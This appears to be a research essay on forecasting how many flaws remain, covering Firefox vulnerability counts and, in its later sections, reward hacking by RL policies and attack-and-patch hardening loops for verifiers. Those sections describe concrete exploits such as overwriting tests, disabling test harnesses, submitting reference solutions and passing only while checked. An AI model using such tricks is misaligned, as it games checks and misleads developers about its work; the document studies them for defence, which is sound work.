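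Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at fixes for several programs, including Mozilla's, and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fixes may therefore have declined because fewer people were working on them. It could also be that fewer people were needed because there were fewer vulnerabilities to fix.

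### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD, nine of Firefox

A longer record makes depletion in OpenBSD more plausible. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended Ozment and Schechter's study to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of which were found after the earlier study ended. Discoveries in old and new code together therefore fell from about 20 a year to about 8. Developers kept adding code throughout, and the number of vulnerabilities per line of new code fluctuated without steadily improving. The most natural explanation for the decline is that developers removed old vulnerabilities faster than they added new ones. But Shi and colleagues didn't measure search effort either, and a drop in interest could account for some of the change.

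They also collected 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox from releases between 2011 and 2020. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over the period, and they concluded that Firefox, like OpenBSD, was becoming more secure.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people had eight years to find vulnerabilities in a release from 2012 but only one year for a release from 2019. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the vulnerabilities in recent releases. The problem is most serious for their measure of "residual" vulnerabilities, which counts those present on a given date that somebody later found and patched. This number has to be zero on the last day of the study, because any vulnerability still undiscovered is missing from the data. The measure would therefore decline towards the end of the study even if the true number of vulnerabilities were growing.

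In 2026, Mozilla fixed a 15-year-old bug in Firefox's code for one web page element and a 20-year-old bug in its code for transforming XML documents. Both bugs were in Firefox for all or nearly all of the nine years that Shi and colleagues examined, but a count that ended in 2020 could not include them.

### How long vulnerabilities live

Another approach is to ask how old vulnerabilities are when developers fix them. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated this for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. They took the lines that each fix changed and used the project's history to estimate when the faulty code was added. The estimate can be wrong for a single vulnerability, but the averages were accurate when they checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced.

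The average vulnerability had been in the code for about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, and about seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a vulnerability that had lasted nine years was about as likely to be fixed in the next year as a new one. With an average of four years, about 8% would still be in the code after ten. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that people eventually found, so the average for all vulnerabilities is probably longer.

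The average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year has been rising. If developers had stopped adding vulnerabilities, the average would rise by close to a year every year as the remaining ones grew older. But it would also rise if a new tool began finding old vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed, or if the code as a whole grew older. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the age of the code accounts for much of the rise. They add that vulnerable code survives for less time than other code and that this gap has widened in some projects, which they take as a possible sign of maturity. Old vulnerabilities have not run out in these projects, but we cannot tell from their ages whether the total number of vulnerabilities has grown or shrunk.

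The ages also don't show that automated testing has cleared out memory-related vulnerabilities, a common kind. Many projects have adopted fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant reduction in the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities after projects introduced them. However, a fuzzer that found many old vulnerabilities would raise the average age at first, which weakens this finding as evidence against fuzzers.

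Their examples from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, show how vulnerabilities can disappear and return without anybody noticing. In one, a developer introduced a memory error in 2015, and about a year later somebody removed it while tidying the code, without marking the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a new feature brought the error back, and developers fixed it again within a month. A discovery curve would show one find, although developers had introduced and removed the fault twice.

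In another Linux case, several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers lacked the same check. Five changes over eight years contributed to the problem, but the database listed it as one vulnerability. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that at least four changes, often made during maintenance, contributed to the average vulnerability.

### Firefox in 2026

The record of 2026 is unusual because the searcher changed abruptly while the program stayed largely the same. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Mozilla's chart of security fixes in Firefox from all sources:

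| Month | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Throughout 2025, the monthly number stayed between 17 and 31. People may have been finding serious flaws in Firefox about as fast as developers added them, but these counts did not mean that few were left. The stock turned out to be at least 400. If it was about that size throughout 2025, that year's searches were finding only about 5% of it each month.

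The change began in February 2026, when Mozilla's security team used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to examine nearly 6,000 C++ files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, this produced 112 separate reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security bugs, 14 of which were high severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148. Its engineers kept looking and, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), found dozens more vulnerabilities, which they fixed in the following updates.

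Next, the team received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The model found 271 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla shipped the fixes in Firefox 150 in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told TechRadar that almost none of the reported bugs were false positives, because the model had to build a test case demonstrating each one.

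The second search, about two months after the first, found 12 times as many vulnerabilities. Nobody could have predicted from the 22 that Opus 4.6 found how many a stronger model would find. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model, because Mozilla had also built software that gave Mythos a workflow similar to a human team's, and the two searches may not have covered the same code. The increase shows that Firefox contained many more vulnerabilities than earlier searches had revealed, but it does not show whether the total number had been growing or shrinking.

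The other fixes in April support the same reading, since Mozilla was evidently searching harder in several ways at once. VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* attributes 41 of the 423 to outside reports and 111 to internal work. The 111 include more bugs found by Mythos, as well as bugs found by other models and by engineers using older methods such as fuzzing. Even without the 271, April's total was 152, about seven times the average for 2025.

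### What came after the April search

Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150 had 41 entries. Its advisories for Firefox 153 in July and Firefox 154 in August had 63 and 58 (Mozilla, 2026). If the April search had found nearly all the existing flaws, these later releases should have needed few fixes for old ones.

| Release | Entries for single vulnerabilities | Entries that group several bugs |
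|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 (April) | 38 | 3 |
| Firefox 153 (July) | 60 | 3 |
| Firefox 154 (August) | 54 | 4 |

These numbers cannot be compared with the 271 or the 423, because a grouped entry may cover any number of bugs. The Next Web notes that Mozilla placed many of the 271 in such groups. The advisories do show that people kept finding individual serious flaws at a steady pace, with 17 single high-severity entries for Firefox 153 and 16 for Firefox 154.

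Most single entries credit someone who was not part of the large April search. Three in July and five in August credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI. The advisories do not list the tools these people used. Outside researchers may have had better models by the summer, so the number of entries could have risen because people searched more rather than because there were more flaws.

One grouped entry from August covers high-severity bugs that were also present in the extended support branch that began with Firefox 115 in 2023. Extended support releases receive security fixes but no new features, so these bugs were almost certainly in the main version of Firefox when Mythos examined it. The April release therefore did not fix every old flaw, either because the April search missed these bugs or because Mozilla needed until August to finish the fixes.

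Another August entry covers high-severity bugs in Firefox 153 but lists no fix for the support branch that began with Firefox 140 in 2025. Mozilla would normally have fixed the bugs in that branch too if it had contained them, so they probably entered the code after mid-2025. If so, they are an example of new faults replacing old ones.

The summer advisories give no sign that serious flaws had become scarce, but they do not rule out depletion, because they mix different searchers and different amounts of effort. The clearest test would be to repeat the April search on a later release with the same model, workflow and amount of computing, and count bugs in old code separately from bugs in new code. A sharp drop in bugs in old code would mean that Mythos had already found most of the bugs it could find there.

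### Mozilla's claim that it can find every defect

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150, is much more optimistic. It argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Mozilla had previously considered this unrealistic because defenders have to find every flaw in a very large program, while attackers need only one. Fuzzers reach some parts of the code much better than others, and few people can find the remaining flaws by reading the code.

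Mozilla says Mythos removes that shortage. Its engineers have found no type or complexity of vulnerability that human experts can find but the model cannot. Attackers have profited from flaws that people could find only through months of costly work, and their advantage shrinks if a defender's model can find the same flaws cheaply.

The argument also holds only if there is a limit to how obscure flaws can be. Mozilla says that elite human researchers could have found every bug Mythos found. It disagrees with commentators who expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds of vulnerability that people cannot yet understand. Its reason is that developers divide a program like Firefox into modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, and that the program is only as complex as its human designers could manage.

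None of the 271 bugs was incomprehensible, but this is weak support for this view. Mythos can report only bugs it can recognise, so its results would not include flaws beyond its ability even if they existed. Experts had also missed some of these bugs for 15 or 20 years, even though they could have found them in principle. Mozilla's point about modular design is stronger because it gives a reason to expect a limit regardless of what one model found.

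Mozilla's conclusion also doesn't follow from the number of flaws being finite, because finding them all can take too long and developers keep adding to Firefox. Suppose 2025 was a steady state, with 21.5 new flaws arriving each month and searchers finding 5% of the existing flaws each month. About 430 flaws would then be present at any time. If a better model raised the monthly share found to 50%, the number present would fall to about 43, and the average flaw would last two months instead of 20.

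That would greatly improve security without requiring anyone to find every defect. Monthly discoveries would return to about 21.5 afterwards, so they would fall from April's 423 even if the supply of flaws never ran out. Mozilla's evidence supports the claim that better models can greatly reduce the number of flaws, but not yet the claim that the number will reach zero.

Attackers can also use better models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos partly to give defenders time to find and patch faults first, but that unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. If attackers obtain an equally capable model before users have installed the fixes, easier fault discovery helps attackers as well as defenders.

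In a footnote, Mozilla adds its own condition, calling human comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems. It warns that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as models improve at finding them. The condition is demanding because developers must limit how their code grows while searching it for flaws. If they fail, a stronger model may find every flaw of the kind known in 2026 while harder ones continue to accumulate.

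## How does a reward-seeking policy differ from a software tester?

Reliability growth models assume a fixed operational profile, which gives each fault a fixed chance of causing a failure on the next run. This is reasonable for ordinary users. A bank's customers don't type an odd date more often because it once crashed the bank's program. But a policy in training tends to repeat an exploit it has found, because the exploit earns reward and every update makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

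The rate φ of an exploit mechanism is then no longer constant, so a forecast that assumes a constant rate can underestimate or overestimate how common exploits will be.

### A thousand audit runs and ten million training attempts

An environment might have ten exploit mechanisms, each of which an untrained policy finds in one attempt in 100,000. Together, the mechanisms appear in about one attempt in 10,000. If the developers run the policy 1,000 times before training and read every attempt, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing any exploit. If they see none, they can say with 95% confidence that the exploit rate is below 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate.

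Training then runs for ten million attempts. Even if the frequencies never changed, each mechanism would turn up about 100 times, and the first exploit would appear after about 10,000 attempts, or 39 updates at 256 attempts per update. The auditors would have needed 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, and about 530,000 for the same chance of seeing all ten mechanisms.

So far the policy differs from a tester only in scale, which a growth model handles correctly. Anyone who knew the ten rates would have forecast about 1,000 exploits during training. The forecast goes wrong because training rewards the policy for the exploits it finds.

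### How a rare exploit becomes common

Take one of the ten mechanisms by itself, and let each rewarded use raise its frequency by a tenth. The policy needs 100,000 attempts on average to hit on it the first time, 91,000 more for the second and 83,000 more for the third. About 24 rewarded uses raise the frequency tenfold, and each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before:

| Rise in the exploit's frequency | Average number of attempts |
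|---|---|
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 |
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 9,900 |

After about 1.1 million attempts, 11% of the training run, the exploit is a few updates away from being the policy's usual behaviour. For most of that time, a developer who read a thousand attempts a week would probably not have seen it. If each reward raises the exploit's frequency by only 1%, reaching the same point takes about ten million attempts, the whole run. How strongly training responds to one reward can therefore determine whether the policy regularly uses the exploit by the end of the run or has barely started to.

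Real training is less regular than this example. Updates between appearances of the exploit can make it less frequent again, and a reward for one exploit can make similar ones more frequent. Still, a fixed rate implies about 100 uses of this mechanism in ten million attempts, whereas a policy that adopts the exploit early will use it millions of times if the environment isn't patched. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound also fails here because it assumes constant rates. With ten mechanisms and 1,000 runs of testing, it gives a maximum of one exploit in 272 attempts, which this policy would exceed.

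Assuming fixed rates is too pessimistic in one respect. A software fault that causes one failure in 100,000 runs can stay hidden for years, but an exploit that starts out equally rare becomes easy to notice once training reinforces it, and developers can then patch it. Reinforcement therefore exposes some rare exploits much sooner than the theory of fault sizes would predict.

How strongly training pushes a policy toward an exploit depends on how much reward its other attempts earn. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write code for graphics processors. In early experiments, a small model often submitted the reference solution it was meant to replace. The paper's explanation is that the model could not write correct code, so the cheating attempts were probably the only ones that earned any reward.

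The training method made this worse. It subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 where one attempt earns 1 by cheating and the rest earn 0, the cheating attempt gets an adjusted score of 3.9. If eight honest attempts also earn 1, they and the cheating attempt each get only 0.9. If all 16 earn 1, every adjusted score is zero, and training no longer favours cheating over honest work.

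Growth models' predictions are therefore too pessimistic for a task that the policy learns to solve honestly. In the library task, a policy that reliably gets the date arithmetic right has nothing to gain by overwriting the tests. This protection is weaker when the reward has no upper limit, as when it measures a program's speed, because cheating may still score higher than the best honest work. After *Kevin*'s developers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, it still cheated on some tasks by rewriting the easy operations and leaving those that took more computation to the existing library. This continued until the developers gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's operations.

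In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) also found more cheating on harder tasks. They planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and had the game software record every use. Across most of the models and games they tested, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with the game's difficulty.

Three models also played the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row with a memory of earlier games. They often played several games before their first cheat, but after that a model "almost certainly hacks again". Nobody was training these models, so the change came entirely from what they remembered. Part of the effect is that a model that has found the answer file knows where to look next time. Two other models never cheated in this set-up, so the result applies to models that have already found an exploit and is little evidence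 of how readily others would find one.

A growth model treats failures as independent, but a log from these games would contain a stretch with few or no exploits, then an almost unbroken run of them, all through one mechanism. An analyst who fitted the model to the first stretch would overestimate reliability, and one who counted every later exploit as a separate discovery would overestimate the number of mechanisms.

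### One exploit hides the others

A policy that uses one exploit in nearly every attempt rarely tries others. If 99% of attempts overwrite the tests, a second exploit that appears in one of every 1,000 remaining attempts appears in only one of every 100,000 attempts overall. Once the developers successfully protect the tests, the second exploit immediately becomes 100 times more frequent, appearing in one of every 1,000 attempts.

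One software fault can also hide others. If a program crashes when it opens a file, testers won't see any faults in the code that would have processed the file. But most growth models assume that fixing one fault doesn't change the rates at which the remaining faults appear. If training keeps returning to one exploit, the log will have long periods with no new exploit mechanisms, then a new one soon after each patch. A growth model fitted during one of these quiet periods would underestimate how many exploits remain.

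The clearest demonstration comes from *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant et al., 2026), which describes work at the games company Electronic Arts on a development version of the hockey game NHL 26. Human playtesters spend hours looking for shots that the computer-controlled goalie handles badly. The company trained a reinforcement-learning agent to look for them instead, by rewarding it for scoring.

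Twenty training runs, each starting from different random settings, produced only two strategies. Nine runs settled on a snapshot from the left and eleven on a backhand from the right. A twenty-first run would probably use one of the same two strategies, but it would be wrong to conclude that the goalie had only two weaknesses.

Fuchs and colleagues next trained agents one after another, and withdrew the reward for any shot of the same type taken within two metres of an earlier agent's usual position. A series of ten runs found the two familiar strategies and eight others. When the developers of the game saw the first results, they recognised six of the strategies as exploits that playtesters had already found. (The rest may include perfectly good ways to score, since the method cannot tell a clever shot from a flaw in the goalie.)

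One series continued for 30 runs. A run counted as a success if it found a new strategy that scored at least 10% of the time.

| Training runs | Successes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 11 to 19 | 6 of 9 |
| 20 to 30 | 3 of 11 |

This looks much more like the records that growth models describe. Every agent started from scratch with the same training method, and none could earn reward by repeating a strategy already found. The falling success rate is decent evidence that new strategies were becoming scarce for this kind of agent. It is weaker evidence that few were left, because a failed run may only have got stuck, and a second series found a strategy that the first had missed.

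The blocking was also incomplete. In one run, about a third of the shots fell outside the two-metre circle, so later agents could still earn reward for them. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not anticipated when they wrote the software that recorded strategies. A developer who blocks exploits in a coding environment faces the same problem, because the description of what to block comes from exploits that somebody has already seen.

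Masking makes patches hard to check too. Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from the next series of runs does not show that the fix worked, because the agents might have settled on something else anyway. Rerunning the old agent is not a reliable test either, because its behavior fits the old goalie so closely that a small change can throw it off while the weakness remains. They recommend that a playtester imitate the old strategy by hand.

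A general exploit can hide many specific ones. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes environments whose designers expected a model to need more than a handful of different exploits. In one, the model could not overwrite or special-case many of the tests, so the designers thought it would have to reason about how to evade each one. Instead, GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, learned one way to disable the whole test harness. The log of such a run would contain only that exploit, so nobody could tell from it how many of the others the model would have used.

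### When training finds little

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is the best evidence that a policy may leave exploits unused. To study how cheating emerges, the non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind could fool a corresponding verifier, and a secure verifier checked whether the program worked. The group trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to cheat "very slowly, if at all" unless the instructions told them to look for exploits.

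In one training run, the gap between the two verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this overstates the cheating, because some of the gap came from programs with unintentional bugs that the weaker verifier missed.

The Qwen models could find more exploits than they used. EleutherAI later fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. So two models can be equally good at finding exploits but differ greatly in how often they use them.

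A developer who attacks an environment with a model instructed to cheat is measuring the first of these. If the policy in training behaves like Qwen, growth curves from such attacks will make the training run look worse than it is. Conversely, a Qwen training log showing little or no exploitation would have led a developer to expect far too little from GPT-OSS in the same environment.

Qwen models can also learn to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that Qwen3-4B, a smaller member of the family, did so in two environments, one with tests it could overwrite and one that partly rewarded flattery in medical conversations. One reason for the difference may be that EleutherAI spread its exploits over 26 kinds. If each kind works on one problem in 26 and the model doesn't carry the habit over from one kind to another, each kind earns rewards a twenty-sixth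 as often. In the earlier example, the climb would then take about 29 million attempts instead of 1.1 million. EleutherAI suspects something similar, that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to others.

### More effort from the same searcher

Developers might hope to make up for a weak audit with more computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what this buys in software testing. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. New bugs were much more expensive, because each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of finds as the previous doubling, or fewer. (They did not run thousands of machines. They compressed the timestamps of recorded runs, so that eight hours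 on one machine counted as one hour on eight.)

They imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, and that running 100 times as many for a month finds five critical ones. After Google fixes those, an attacker would need another 100-fold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month.

If exploits followed the same pattern and each doubling of effort revealed one new mechanism, going from 1,000 audit runs to ten million training attempts would reveal about 13. Another ten million attempts would reveal only one more. The Musa-Okumoto model has the same logarithmic growth. This is fairly reassuring for a fixed searcher, since even a much longer search finds few new mechanisms.

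However, the probability model behind the result gives every bug a fixed chance of appearing on each input. This isn't true of a policy, or of many modern fuzzers. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations on it, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise as it works. *STADS* (2018), which first applied methods for counting animal species to fuzzing, reported in a preliminary study that its estimates performed well even for such a fuzzer.

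In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that risk estimates designed for fuzzers that do not learn are systematically and substantially too low for greybox fuzzers, which do. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. So even in software, standard forecasts have been too optimistic when the searcher improves as it runs.

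A policy is a harder case than a greybox fuzzer because the two adapt towards different things. The fuzzer keeps inputs that produce new behaviour, which lead it into unexplored parts of the program. Training reinforces behaviour that earns reward, which can keep a policy on the same exploit until a patch removes the reward. The fuzzer therefore makes discoveries fairly steadily, whereas a policy can stop finding new exploits for reasons unrelated to those that remain.

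### A different searcher

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, show what new searchers can add. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 programmes on the platform HackerOne. Each researcher found a limited number of bugs in a given programme, and further finds quickly became less likely. But the total number of finds grew slightly faster than the number of researchers. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds.

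Maillart and colleagues take this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory that each tester brings different habits and so, in effect, a different operational profile. Maillart's group advises companies to recruit newcomers rather than try harder to keep successful researchers. The comparison doesn't prove that newcomers cause the extra finds, since a programme with many easy bugs may also attract more people. Still, the limit on each person's finds would be hard to explain if everyone searched the same way.

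Their data also show how a changing crowd of researchers affects the rate of discovery. When a programme had been running ten times as long, its rate of discovery was still about 40% of the earlier rate, compared with 10% on a 1/t curve. A forecast based on one tester's decline would therefore have been too hopeful. Existing programmes also received fewer reports whenever new ones opened, so part of the decline came from researchers leaving. Treating that part as a sign that the remaining bugs were hard to find would also make a forecast too hopeful.

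Language models differ in a similar way. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models in an environment with several known exploits, after they had read documents describing how the tests worked. All four learned to cheat, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the run early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly tampered with the test configuration. In Roth and colleagues' games, Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden answer in 56% of runs and read its opponent's secret instructions in 26%. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 10% and 60%. Developers who had patched only the exploits one of these models used would still have learned a lot from the other's runs.

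Training can change how a policy searches for exploits. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four kinds of planted loophole. In two of them, models found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and used it increasingly often. Exploits became more frequent as the models became more capable, and a model that had learned one exploit generally found others faster. Growth models are too optimistic here because they assume that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding the next. The policy keeps whatever it learned from using an exploit even after the exploit is patched.

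A better searcher does no harm if it speeds up attackers and defenders equally. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, proved that under the standard assumptions of reliability growth theory, anything that helps attackers find vulnerabilities faster helps defenders exactly as much. On the 1/t curve, failures arrive at a rate of k/t after t hours of testing. If everyone searches ten times as fast, the defenders do the equivalent of 10t hours of testing, which cuts the rate to k/(10t). But the attackers also do ten hours' worth of searching in each hour, so they still find vulnerabilities at a rate of k/t.

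The cancellation requires both sides to improve together. If auditors test an environment for t hours with an early version of the policy, and training then makes the policy search ten times as fast, exploits will arrive at ten times the rate the auditors forecast. That assumes the policy still looks in the same places, but a better searcher may also find flaws that earlier ones missed, as happened in Firefox. Patching during training, as Lu and colleagues do, at least keeps the defenders up to date with the policy.

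## What happens when environments are attacked and patched over many rounds?

In five studies from 2026, researchers attacked environments, patched the flaws they found and attacked again, for two to 100 rounds. Three concern verifiers that are programs. The other two concern rewards that depend on rules written in ordinary language, and their results are less encouraging.

### How a hardening loop works

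A *hardening loop* uses language models to attack a verifier and repair it. In the version that Zeng and colleagues built, an attacking model gets up to three attempts per round to earn the reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code, which is meant to compensate for it being weaker than the models that will later be run in the environment. If an attempt earns the reward, another model judges whether it was an exploit or a legitimate solution.

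A fixing model then analyzes the exploit and proposes a patch. If the patch fails the review, the replay of known solutions, or the fresh honest attempt described earlier, the fixer receives the reason and tries again. The next round attacks the patched version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It ends early if all three attacks in a round fail, as long as the fixer has already had a patch accepted and no earlier attack on the same version earned the reward.

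In one KernelBench task, the goal is to write a faster program for averaging a large array of numbers. The attacker first overwrote the stored right answers. After a patch, it read them instead, and after a second patch, it altered the reference program that produces them. After a third, its program returned correct results only while the verifier was checking them. The fixer then made the verifier check every timed run, but all the runs had the same input, so the attacker reused a single stored result. The fifth patch gave each run a fresh input. The next three attacks failed, and the loop stopped.

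This is the pattern that Arbital's article predicts, but the sequence also ended after five patches, at least for this attacker.

### Fifteen rounds on Terminal Bench

Zeng and colleagues ran their loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna was both attacker and fixer. They then tested the verifiers from several rounds with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts per task under each condition. An attack counted as a success if it earned the full reward and a judge model confirmed it was an exploit.

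| Round | Unhinted attack success | Fall per round (points) | Verifier-aware attack success | Fall per round (points) | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | | 96.1% | | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 5.9 | 76.8% | 9.6 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 1.7 | 72.9% | 1.3 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 0.1 | 67.0% | 1.2 | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 0.1 | 63.1% | 0.8 | 91.2% |

Before round 0, the researchers moved the verifier into a separate workspace, which cut unhinted success from 69.9%. The legitimate solve rate hardly changed after round 0, so the later falls in attack success did not come from verifiers rejecting nearly everything.

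The closest equivalent of an attack success rate in a growth model is the failure intensity. If we draw the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto intensities through the figures for rounds 0 and 2 and extend them to round 15, both fall much too far:

| Series | Goel-Okumoto forecast | Musa-Okumoto forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted | 0.7% | 5.2% | 12.1% |
| Verifier-aware | 18% | 33% | 63.1% |

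The unhinted series looks like a Goel-Okumoto decline that levels off above zero. A curve that starts at 30.1% and falls towards 12%, closing about 40% of the remaining gap each round, comes within one percentage point of every figure. The last three figures are 40, 39 and 37 successes in 306 attempts each, so there is no real evidence of a fall after round 5.

The success rate in the verifier-aware series was still falling at the end. From round 2 onwards, Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves both fit it to within about a percentage point. Extended to round 100, the Goel-Okumoto curve gives about 17% and the Musa-Okumoto curve about 29%. Each series has only five data points, which is too few to choose between the curves, and either forecast could be badly wrong.

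The success rate is also a poor measure of the number of flaws. If a task has five exploit mechanisms and patches close four of them, an attacker who always finds the fifth still succeeds every time. In round 0, at least one unhinted attack succeeded on 48 of the 102 tasks, and 64% of the attempts on those 48 tasks succeeded. In round 15, at least one succeeded on only 18 tasks, but 69% of the attempts on those 18 succeeded. The average success rate therefore fell mostly because the loop made many tasks withstand all three attempts, while the other tasks remained about as easy to exploit as before.

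Two features of the loop could explain the floor. It patches only what Luna finds, so a flaw that Luna cannot find stays open however many rounds follow. It also stops changing a task's verifier once Luna has failed three times on that task. A flat stretch after round 5 would then show that the loop had few flaws left that it could patch, even if plenty of others remained.

After the last round, verifier-aware attacks still succeeded on 73 of the 102 tasks, which rules out the first meaning of convergence, that no exploit mechanism remains, for those 73. The results also count against the fourth meaning, that success stays at zero for stronger attackers. Still, hardening by a weak model gave protection against a strong one. Across Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA (a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks), Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without hints before hardening. Afterwards,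 201 of these withstood all three unhinted attempts, though three attempts prove little about any single task.

Most of the benefit came early, but the later rounds also helped. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on the round-0 version of each task and had the fixer make one repair for all of them. With the same checks on honest work, the success rate of verifier-aware attacks was 83.3% after this single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

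They attribute this to flaws that come to light only when attackers face the patched verifier. In a task about fixing a bug in the astronomy software Astropy, the single repair added protected tests but left them dependent on a helper function that an attacker could tamper with. In the loop, the attacker tampered with this function and then with its replacement, and the fixer finally removed the dependence. Opus 5 beat the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

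### KernelBench and the meaning of zero

Zhong and colleagues ran a similar loop on 100 KernelBench tasks at once, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as attacker and fixer. Because the tasks share their grading code, the fixers could copy useful patches from one task to another through a common store. In some rounds, a task's fixer only imported patches and no attack took place. The researchers stopped the run after about 24 hours and 14 completed rounds.

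They measured progress on one task because all tasks share the same grading code. They collected one set of submissions from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored it against the verifiers from different rounds. The set contained 133 attacks based on published exploits, 49 attacks made without hints and 49 honest solutions.

An oversight complicates the results. To save computing time, the loop checked patches only against KernelBench's own reference solution. That solution does not use the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so the loop accepted several patches that disabled the function, even though most legitimate solutions need it. After the run, the researchers had the fixer loosen two excessive restrictions in the final verifier, then made the same changes to the earlier ones.

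| Round | Hinted attacks, as patched | Unhinted attacks, as patched | Honest solutions, as patched | Hinted attacks, loosened | Unhinted attacks, loosened | Honest solutions, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | – | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

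Before any patching, 62% of hinted attacks, 76% of unhinted attacks and 98% of honest solutions succeeded. In round 5 the patched verifier looked nearly secure, but it also rejected every honest solution, which made it useless for training. A chart of attack success alone would have shown steady progress through that round. After the researchers loosened the verifier, 61% of unhinted attacks succeeded, far more than in round 2. That figure may somewhat overstate how vulnerable the round 5 verifier was, because the researchers designed the loosening for a later verifier and it may have removed a check that still mattered.

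The zeros from round 8 onwards are more reliable, because loosening the verifier did not bring any of the attacks back. Successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 also fell to zero at that point. Convergence in the third sense, where a given attacker's success rate falls to zero, seems to hold for these attackers on this task.

But the loop's own attacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to its access to the verifier's code, which led it beyond the published exploits. On one task, it inflated its score by slowing down the program it was competing against. Attackers inside the loop used this trick successfully twice, but it appeared in none of 49 attempts made on that task without hints. There is therefore no sign that new exploit mechanisms were becoming rare for an attacker with the code, even though outside attackers had not succeeded for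 several rounds.

The loop also stopped too early when its attacker could not read the code. In a version without code access or shared patches, the attacks failed after two rounds and the task counted as robust. Opus 4.7, which was not the loop's attacker, then succeeded in 61% of its unhinted attempts, the same rate as before patching.

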